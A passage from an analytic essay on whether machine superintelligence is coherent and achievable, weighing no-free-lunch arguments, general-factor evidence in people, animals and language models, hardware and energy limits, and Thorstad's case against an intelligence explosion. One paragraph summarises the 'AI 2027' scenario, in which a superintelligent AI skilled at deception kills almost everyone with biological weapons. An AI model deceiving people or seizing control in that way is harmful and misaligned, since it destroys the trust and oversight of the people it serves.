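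One form of the claim that there is no scale of intelligence is that intelligence does not come in amounts. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes this objection to Altman's claim that "linearly increasing intelligence" brings more than exponential increases in economic value. Altman's claim makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. The essay also objects to a comparison by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. School grades can measure the distance between the two models only if children develop along one dimension, and their development may instead be a series of different kinds of change.

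This is a fair criticism of anyone who draws a line through those grades and extends it. But people can often say which of two things is greater without having units for either. Geologists long ranked minerals by hardness by testing which scratched which, although the ranks did not show how much harder one mineral was than the next. Kelly makes a stronger claim than the newsletter, because he denies that minds can be ranked at all.

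### The "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet supported his view with a mathematical result. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, averaged over every possible problem, all search methods perform equally well. This is one of several "no free lunch" theorems, and Wolpert had proved a similar one about learning from examples. For any two search methods, $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2)$$

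Here *f* is a problem, which assigns a value to each candidate solution, and *m* is the number of different candidates the method has tried. *d<sub>m</sub>* is the sequence of values it has found. Each side of the equation adds up the probability of finding that sequence over all possible problems. The two sums are equal, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

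For example, imagine a world that lasts four days, each of them wet or dry. There are 16 such worlds. A forecaster sees the first three days and predicts the fourth. Whatever she has seen fits two worlds, one in which the fourth day is wet and one in which it is dry. Any rule she uses, whether "tomorrow will be like today" or "tomorrow will be the opposite of today", is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16 worlds.

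The tie depends on giving every world the same weight. If the weather each day has an 80 per cent chance of being the same as the day before, the first forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent. The theorem is still true, but the worlds in which the second forecaster does better hardly ever occur.

Most of the worlds in the theorem's average contain no pattern at all. Any fixed binary code can shorten fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s by more than ten digits. The rest are close to random noise, which nobody can predict. In our world, by contrast, objects persist, the same physical laws hold everywhere, and most things resemble their neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this point in his reply to Chollet in December 2017. A mind that does well in an orderly universe may do worse in disorderly ones as a result, but it will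 never have to live in those.

The theorem doesn't rule out superintelligence, because the same reasoning would rule out any difference in ability between people and mice. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than a mouse, and neither does better than random guessing. Yet people are better than mice at many things, so the theorem also leaves open the possibility that machines could be better than people at those things.

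It is even possible to define a single scale that takes the theorem into account. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

In Legg and Hutter's formula, *π* is the agent, *V* is the total reward it can expect to earn in an environment *μ*, and *K(μ)* is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra binary digit in that program halves the environment's weight, so an agent gets a high score if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones. "Smarter" then has an exact meaning, which is having a higher score. But no program can calculate *K* in every case, and its value depends on the programming language. With a contrived choice of language, a stupid agent could get an excellent score. The formula shows that a general scale is logically possible, but not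 that Legg and Hutter chose the right weights.

Chollet could accept all this and still be right that a mind fitted to an orderly universe is specialised in the theorem's sense. But minds specialised in that sense can differ enormously in breadth. Yudkowsky replied that people solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. People managed this even though nothing in our ancestors' lives rewarded skill at landing spacecraft.

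Chollet is right that upbringing matters, but the brain matters too. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home as if she were their child. After years of teaching, she could say about four words. The same books and teachers produce very different results in different brains, and machines can already read the books people learn from.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a given range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He thought the range for a human-like AI should be the tasks people can learn. His definition makes intelligence relative to a range of tasks, but a machine could still learn those tasks more efficiently than any person.

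### Being better at everything without a single scale

Suppose that Ann scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in cooking, while Ben scores 60 and 70. Nobody can say which of them is better overall without deciding how much each subject matters. Now suppose that Clara scores 95 and 90. She is better than both of them whatever the weights. In general, a machine *M* outdoes a person *H* across the board if

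$$s_i(M)>s_i(H)\quad\text{for every task } i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score on task *i*. This comparison needs a way to judge performance on each task, but it doesn't need a way to add the tasks together. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is of nearly this kind, except that it allows a few failures and requires the margin to be large.

Squirrels remember where acorns are buried better than humans do, but they are worse at algebra, so neither is better at everything. Kelly infers from cases like this that no mind could be better than humans at everything. That doesn't follow, because these cases only show that in some pairs of minds, each is better at something.

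Ben Garfinkel and several colleagues, including Max Tegmark, parodied this inference in a paper on April Fools' Day 2017. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments was that largeness has no single meaning, since an object can be tall, heavy or wide. Another was that people and machines together will always be larger than machines alone.

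Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, used the joke against Pinker in 2026. It can be hard to say whether a snake or a person is bigger, because a snake may be many feet long but only a few inches high, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. He concludes that words such as "big" can be ambiguous in close cases and still be perfectly useful in extreme ones.

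The parody shows that things can be compared even when they vary in many dimensions, but it can't show that minds are like ships. A shipbuilder can easily increase length, width and height together, whereas improving a mind in one respect might make it worse in another. Kelly makes this objection, saying that engineers always face trade-offs and that a machine for doing everything will do each thing less well than a machine built for that task.

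He may well be right about that comparison, but a superintelligence has to outdo people, and people are not the best possible specialists at anything a machine has so far been built to do. [Kelly's calculator is a case in point.]

A machine could also contain many specialised programs and choose among them. This is easier to imagine if, as Pinker suggests, human intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems. A machine might then have a larger collection, or better versions of the same mechanisms, without needing any general ingredient.

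This comparison concerns only how well humans and machines perform each task, so it can be made even if, as Riemer and Peter argue, the two are not advancing along a single scale.

### Aaronson's faster Einstein

Pinker debated these questions in 2022 with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who published the exchange on his blog. Pinker wrote that most descriptions of AGI are either circular, because they define it as smarter than people in every way without explaining "smarter", or mystical, because they credit it with the power to solve any problem.

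Aaronson replied by asking Pinker to imagine a machine that thinks as Albert Einstein did, but thousands of times faster. At a thousand times the speed, a year of thought would take about nine hours. Aaronson thought such a machine would deserve to be called superintelligent, and that anyone could understand what it was without a theory of intelligence.

Pinker answered that "superintelligence" is like "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, great strength and X-ray vision, and would recognise Superman on meeting him, but that doesn't mean some advanced physiology produces all these abilities, or that athletes could acquire them by taking more steroids. People will build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology, but the word "superpower" is useless for understanding how any of them work.

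Pinker's Superman analogy is a good argument against expecting a description to tell engineers what to build. It counts against the complete-science claim, and against anyone who assumes that scaling must lead to superintelligence because it has improved LLMs so far. But the analogy also implies that the description has a meaning, since we would recognize Superman if we saw him. And it is weaker for Einstein, because he existed. His brain shows that matter can think as he did, and neurons are slow compared with electronic circuits, so it is hard to see why the same thinking could not happen faster.

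A faster Einstein would do at least as well as the original at anything that depends on thought alone. Whether he would be more intelligent depends partly on how the word is defined. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, while Bostrom treats a mind that is merely much faster as one form of superintelligence. Speed also wouldn't make Einstein a great novelist, so he still wouldn't excel in virtually all domains. But the example does show that one mind can be clearly superior to another even if we have no general theory of intelligence. How much a faster mind would gain if it had to wait for experiments is a separate question.

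### The open letters of 2026

The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling formal debates a spectator sport, and set out his objections instead.

Pinker complains, in a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, that predictions of disaster treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says people extrapolate this quantity from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter, he also thinks stories of a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to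 dominate. That objection is about what a superintelligence would want, so it leaves open whether one could exist.

Superintelligence doesn't require the omniscience that Pinker rightly rejects. A machine could greatly exceed people in almost every field and still lack a great deal of knowledge.

Alexander answers that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still, until at some point they surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below the human level. He adds that Pinker has doubted further improvement before and been wrong.

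This argument combines a claim about what "smarter" means with a forecast. The claim about meaning seems right, because a model that does better than its predecessor at nearly everything can be called smarter overall without measuring intelligence on a single scale. The forecast needs more support. Not knowing where progress will level off is a reason not to assume it will stop just short of human ability, but it isn't evidence that present methods will surpass that level.

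Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which begins with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI develops cures for most diseases and ends poverty, and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This AI excels at medicine, economics, engineering and deception. Whether one system is likely to be good at so many things depends partly on whether abilities tend to occur together.

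### The common factor in people and animals

In people, they do. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests. They summarise it with a common factor, which Spearman called *g*. In the simplest model, person *i*'s score on test *j* is

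$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+e_{ij}$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the person's level on the common factor, *λ<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly test *j* depends on it, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is everything else, including luck. If the scores and *g* are in standard units and the *e* terms are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *λ*s, so tests with *λ*s of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56. The common factor usually accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation in a broad set of tests, so people with the same *g* can still have quite different strengths.

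A common factor need not have a single cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate artificial test scores. Each score was the sum of many small independent elements, and different tests drew on overlapping sets of them. The scores showed the pattern Spearman had found, although Thomson had put no general ability into them. In 2022 Pinker, who accepts that *g* exists, compared it to horsepower, which is a real and useful measure of cars but does not explain how a car moves.

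The factor also describes only how people differ. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face or follow a simple story, so these abilities barely affect differences in their scores, and IQ tests largely leave them out. A machine could do very well on such a test and still lack abilities that the test's designers took for granted.

Alexander argues that the pattern extends to other species. He cites studies of rats and a comparison of primates by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland. They counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, learning from others and deception, in 62 primate species. After adjusting for how much scientists had studied each species, they found that species that scored highly on one measure tended to score highly on the rest. This is evidence that, at least among primates, Kelly's space of minds has something like a main axis.

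Evidence from a wider range of animals is thinner. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species of mammals and birds, but on only two tasks, both of which measured self-control. In one, an animal had to reach food through the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing at it through the wall. Species with larger brains generally did better. In 2016, another team found that ravens did about as well on the tube task as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. Alexander suggests that the number of neurons may matter most, which could explain the ravens' results, because birds have densely packed neurons. But two tests of self-control can't show that an animal's abilities in general rise and fall together.

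### The common factor in AI models

The evidence is stronger for AI. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined the scores of about a hundred publicly available language models on benchmarks of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination captured about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. Within a family of similar models, the score on the first combination rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

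In this result, one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance across the whole set of benchmarks. Alexander describes it as explaining that much on any benchmark, but it may explain much less on some of them. The result is still a problem for Pinker, because scores would be less likely to rise together if each ability required its own mechanism and developers had to add these one by one. Alexander also notes that models often improve at skills nobody specifically trained them in.

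The research organisation Epoch AI builds a similar idea into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks in one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's overall capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The constant *α* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50 per cent. If *α(C − D)* is 2, it should score 88 per cent. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167.

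The index is useful for tracking progress, but it can't prove that capability is one-dimensional, because its formula is based on that assumption. Its units are also arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a third more intelligent than GPT-4, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

The common factor among models may also have little to do with the nature of intelligence. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods than older ones, and these help with almost everything. Rich countries likewise tend to have better roads, hospitals and universities than poor ones because they have the money to pay for them all, although a road has little in common with a hospital. The common factor still shows that developers have found a way to improve many abilities at once. That matters for whether they can build a superintelligence,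 even if no single thing called intelligence underlies those abilities.

None of this places people on the same scale as the models. Researchers estimate the factor by comparing models with one another, all of which have similar designs and learn from similar data. A person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly follow a cartoon, so we are used to inferring easy skills from hard ones. That inference is unreliable for LLMs, which still fail at some things any child can do.

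Alexander accepts that AI is "spiky", or much better at some things than others. He expects people to stay ahead at some tasks for a while, but thinks that if models continue to improve, they will eventually overtake us even at what they are relatively bad at. This follows if every ability keeps rising with the common factor and none levels off below the human standard. A common factor makes that more plausible but does not guarantee it. Suppose people lead by 40 points on two tasks, and models gain 10 points a year on one and 1 point a year on the other. Models would catch up in four years on the first and forty on the second, and their average score would show little of this difference.

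Benchmarks may also make progress look more even than it is. Researchers tend to write tests for skills that are easy to score and that models could plausibly learn, and developers then train their models to do well on those tests. It is harder to measure whether someone is a good friend in a crisis or a wise manager of a failing school, so those abilities hardly affect the factor. A fairer test of Alexander's forecast would use tasks that had no benchmark when developers trained the model.

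## Physical and economic limits on how far machine intelligence can grow

Alexander expects AI models to overtake people if they keep improving. Some critics accept that physics permits machines that surpass people but argue that progress will stop first, because chips, money or experiments will not keep up. Dettmers, who had spent years finding ways to run neural networks on less hardware, made this case in his December 2025 blog post, "Why AGI Will Not Happen".

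### Dettmers on the cost of computing

Dettmers argues that computing is a physical process, which he complains people ignore when they talk about superintelligence. A chip has to bring numbers together from different places before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient, but they have improved the movement of data less. Chips therefore keep small stores of data, called caches, right beside the arithmetic circuits, and larger caches further away. The larger ones use the same technology but are slower because signals have further to travel. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic circuits, but its memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

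Published figures support him on this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that one operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (10<sup>-15</sup> joules each), and that fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Programmers reduce the energy used for fetching by using each number many times after it arrives, but they can't eliminate it.

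Dettmers also thinks that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, have almost stopped improving. By his account, their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and later gains came from changes that designers can make only once. One was to store numbers less precisely. A chip can handle more numbers at a time if each takes up 8 bits instead of 16, and more still at 4 bits. But a 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so precision can't be reduced much further. He expects that gains from improving how racks of chips work together will run out in 2026 or 2027.

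Hardware matters so much because, in his view, "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose that a model's ability *P* rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it:

$$P = a\log_{10}(B\times H)$$

Here *B* is the developer's budget and *H* is how much computing a dollar buys. Each tenfold increase in computing adds a constant amount, *a*, to the model's ability. While *H* grew exponentially, developers could make steady progress without spending much more each time. If *H* stops growing, the budget has to rise tenfold for each further gain of *a*. A developer who spent $1 billion on one model would need $10 billion for the next and $100 billion for the one after that.

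Technology companies could not keep multiplying their capital spending for long. According to the Korea Times article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect a combined capital spend of about $760 billion in 2026. Ten times that sum would be roughly a quarter of the United States' annual output, and a hundred times would be more than half of the world's.

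Dettmers estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left and suggested that Google's Gemini might already mark a plateau. He was wrong about the plateau, since the leading models of late 2026 were clearly better than those of 2025, but his two-year estimate runs until December 2027.

He has two further reasons for rejecting AGI and superintelligence. The first is that an AGI must be able to do physical work at a reasonable cost, and he thinks the data needed to train robots is too expensive to collect. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require physical work. His second reason is that a superintelligence could not improve itself much, because the Transformer is already close to the best design that physics allows. That may be true of how efficiently the Transformer moves and combines information on a chip, but another method might still learn more from the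 same data, as children do when they learn to talk.

Dettmers himself provides some evidence that software can make up for hardware. He points out that small companies such as Moonshot AI have used far fewer resources to build models on par with the leading ones. He means this as a warning to investors in data centres, but it also suggests that progress could continue after chips stop improving.

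### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president of Together AI, replied within days in an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Developers often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity when training a model, and less than 10 per cent when people use it. Fu thinks that better software could recover much of the rest. He adds that existing models are a poor guide to what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs could do, because developers trained those models on older chips.

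Full use of the chips would make training at most five times faster. Under the logarithmic formula, that gives about 0.7 of the gain from a tenfold speedup, so it would delay the limit Dettmers describes without removing it. Some of the idle time may be a sign of that limit, if the circuits are waiting for data.

Fu also expected gains from training models with 4-bit numbers. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this now works at close to 16-bit accuracy on recent NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA says its Blackwell Ultra chips multiply matrices, the main operation in an LLM, seven times as fast as its previous generation. These are the manufacturer's own claims, and a faster chip is not necessarily better value. They suggest that Fu was right about the near future. But Dettmers had already counted 4-bit precision as the last of the one-off gains, and the new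 chips don't show where further gains will come from.

The two men disagree less about today's AI than the titles of their essays suggest. In the January 2026 MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, they discussed the essays and both recommended AI agents for practical work. Dettmers wrote the same month that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text.

### The energy limit set by physics

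The limits of today's chips are not limits set by nature. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

$$E = k_BT\ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature and *k<sub>B</sub>* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible pairs of inputs went in.

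The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's minimum, that would pay for

$$\frac{20}{2.9\times10^{-21}}\approx 7\times10^{21}$$

erasures a second. This is a ceiling, and the brain may do far less. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts, compared several ways of estimating how much computing it would take to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> a second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

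| | Per second |
|---|---|
| Range that Carlsmith finds plausible for the brain's tasks | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations |
| One NVIDIA H100 chip, on 16-bit numbers | 10<sup>15</sup> operations |
| Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations |
| Bit erasures that 20 watts could pay for at room temperature | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures |

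If Carlsmith is right, a single H100 may already do enough arithmetic to match a brain, although it uses several hundred watts. He warns against concluding from this that human-level AI is close. A machine also needs enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

Training takes much more computing than running the finished system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. A human brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would do about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first thirty years, or about a billion seconds. Ten thousand H100s could do as many in little more than a day at full speed, or in about six days at the 20 per cent that Fu reports. Nobody knows how to write a program that learns as efficiently as a child, but if people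 could, existing hardware might well be enough to train it.

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient present chip technology could become. They added up the least energy a chip might need to switch its transistors and charge its wires, and allowed for leakage current. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. On 20 watts, such a chip would do about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, near the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. The estimate is very uncertain, and engineers may never reach this upper limit.

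They also cite a study that found the energy efficiency of GPUs had doubled about every 2.7 years for fifteen years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about twenty years. This casts some doubt on the claim that hardware has only a year or two of improvement left, though GPUs can do more computation per joule without doing more per dollar.

Even at that limit, each 4-bit operation would use as much energy as erasing about 74,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because one operation switches many transistors and each switch needs extra energy to be reliable. The rest depends on how engineers build chips. In principle, they could even get below Landauer's minimum with reversible circuits, which never discard information, so their inputs can always be reconstructed from their outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes this as the only way around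 the limit. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because such chips would require very different hardware.

A machine can use far more power than the 20 watts a human brain runs on. Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a baby with a larger brain. That would limit animals, but machines get their energy from power stations. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chips would cost more than the electricity. Physics limits how much any machine can compute, but this limit seems to be far above the human level.

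### Thorstad on how fast intelligence could grow

A machine that is physically possible and affordable might still improve very slowly. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses this point against the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the explosion have given too little reason to expect the growth it requires. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he does not say that an explosion is physically impossible.

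If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with 20 years if it doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in less than 18 months, and then approaches infinity.

A simple equation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that AI systems with intelligence *I* do the research on their successors, and that

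$$\frac{dI}{dt}=kI^{\,p}$$

where *k* is a constant. If *p* is 1, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If *p* is more than 1, the percentage keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If *p* is less than 1, intelligence still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to saying that *p* is at least 1. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that growth could stay so fast:

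1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck can slow down the whole process.
4. Growth runs into physical constraints, such as the size of atoms and the cost of chip factories.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The first reason only puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, and Thorstad argues that they haven't met it. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when many easy discoveries remained. Bostrom argued that intelligence would rise fast if much skilled effort went into improving it while improvements stayed easy. For example,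 he said, an AI trained on little data could improve by reading a whole library. Thorstad accepts that this might produce a quick gain, but says a machine can make that gain only once.

World population shows why fast growth is a poor guide to the future. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

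### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and harder to fool. He cites figures showing that each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found a similar decline in computing. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

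These figures can also support the other side. Chips improved exponentially for over forty years, even though research on them became steadily less productive, because companies kept adding researchers. Falling productivity slows progress only when research effort doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. The 18-fold increase in research effort over that time was only about 7 per cent a year. If AI systems could do the research, a company could add researchers by running more copies, and their number might grow much faster than that.

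Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it. He also notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. That seems right, so the outcome depends on numbers that nobody yet knows well. More copies of an AI also need more chips, so the cost of hardware could hold back research even if ideas did not run out.

Thorstad claims that intelligence lags behind computing power. He relies partly on a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains at chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. He also points out that the best circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

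However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo rating points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points to about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Steady gains were enough for computers to overtake every human player at chess and Go. A superintelligence that took fifty years to develop would prove Dettmers wrong but would not count against Thorstad's argument.

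### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

Thorstad's third reason, the bottleneck, also appears in a 2026 Korea Times article by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management. Mukunda argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics. Cancer research needs experiments on living bodies, which can take years to respond. A more intelligent researcher may choose better drugs to test, but she still has to wait five years to learn whether patients survive that long.

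A rule that programmers call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test in patients. Even if AI designed it instantly, testing would still take six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit, the whole process would be at most ten times as fast.

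Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tests the idea in a simulation. Hendrik Luuk, who works for the drug company Pfizer, defines an agent's intelligence as a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the agent picks the best available hypothesis to test, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

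$$\pi(\beta)=\beta+(1-\beta)r$$

When one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with *β* = 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the first is nearly five times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). Each test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. Even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

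Some of these results follow from the assumptions. The limit is nine-fold because Luuk gives the ordinary agent a *β* of 0.1. If people choose well only one time in a thousand, the limit is close to a thousand. His agents also can't design a faster test or replace one with a calculation, although much of the skill in science is finding such shortcuts. Real laboratories can run many tests at once. If a company chose its drugs so well that half worked instead of one in ten, it would get five times as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even though each trial took as long as before.

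Clinical trials take a minimum amount of time that better reasoning can't shorten. This limits how soon a superintelligence could cure cancer, but it doesn't stop developers from building one, because they test new AI systems on computers. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. It still exists, because large training runs take time and many chips, and researchers often need the results of one run before they can plan the next.

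Mukunda uses the Manhattan Project to show that brilliant people also need materials. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost. About 80 per cent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Spending on AI research may be split in a similar way, with data centres in place of the plants.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

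By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the work of building AI, so researchers could begin to measure the effect. The Korea Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers merge into the company's software. That figure doesn't measure how fast research is going. If engineers had spent 40 per cent of their time writing code and Claude reduced that to nothing, they would work only about 1.7 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the pace, AI has to save half the total time that research takes, which includes deciding what to try and waiting for results.

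Anthropic looked in 2026 for a sustained doubling of its research pace caused by AI and found none. This does not rule out a smaller gain, such as a 50 per cent faster pace, which would make a large difference over several years.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in the same year that the feedback loops between AI and AI research are not yet self-sustaining but are getting stronger. A self-sustaining loop, with *p* of at least 1 in the equation for self-improvement, would keep up its pace without developers adding ever more people, chips and money. Their estimate is evidence against the view that an intelligence explosion has begun. It also gives some reason to doubt Dettmers's claim that self-improvement can only fill small gaps, though the loops could still level off.

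Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought have modelled what might happen if AI took over AI research completely. According to The Korea Times, they see about a 60 per cent chance that this would compress three years of progress into one, even though they assume that returns fall as software approaches its limits. That pace would still be far slower than Bostrom's eighteen months to infinity. The forecast depends on full automation, which no company has achieved. Until one does, it will be hard to tell how much of any acceleration is due to AI, because companies are also buying more chips and hiring more researchers.

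## Whether machines can make discoveries of the first rank

Some critics expect AI systems never to have important ideas of their own, even if they write most of a laboratory's code. These critics accept that a machine can become extremely competent at tasks people have already defined, but they think the discoveries that change a field require an originality that machines lack. If they are right, even a very fast machine would not surpass the best scientists.

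### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The argument is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished building. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

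Turing replied to Lovelace's remark in 1950, pointing out that her lack of evidence that machines could do more did not mean that no machine ever would. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. If a machine's output is unoriginal because it results from instructions and inputs, a person's ideas may be unoriginal too, because they result from genes, upbringing and reading.

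A weaker version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. For example, the axioms of arithmetic fit on one page, but mathematicians have spent centuries finding out what they imply.

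Lovelace's remark applies less well to LLMs than to Babbage's machine, because developers train an LLM instead of writing out instructions for what it does.

### Wolf on good students and great scientists

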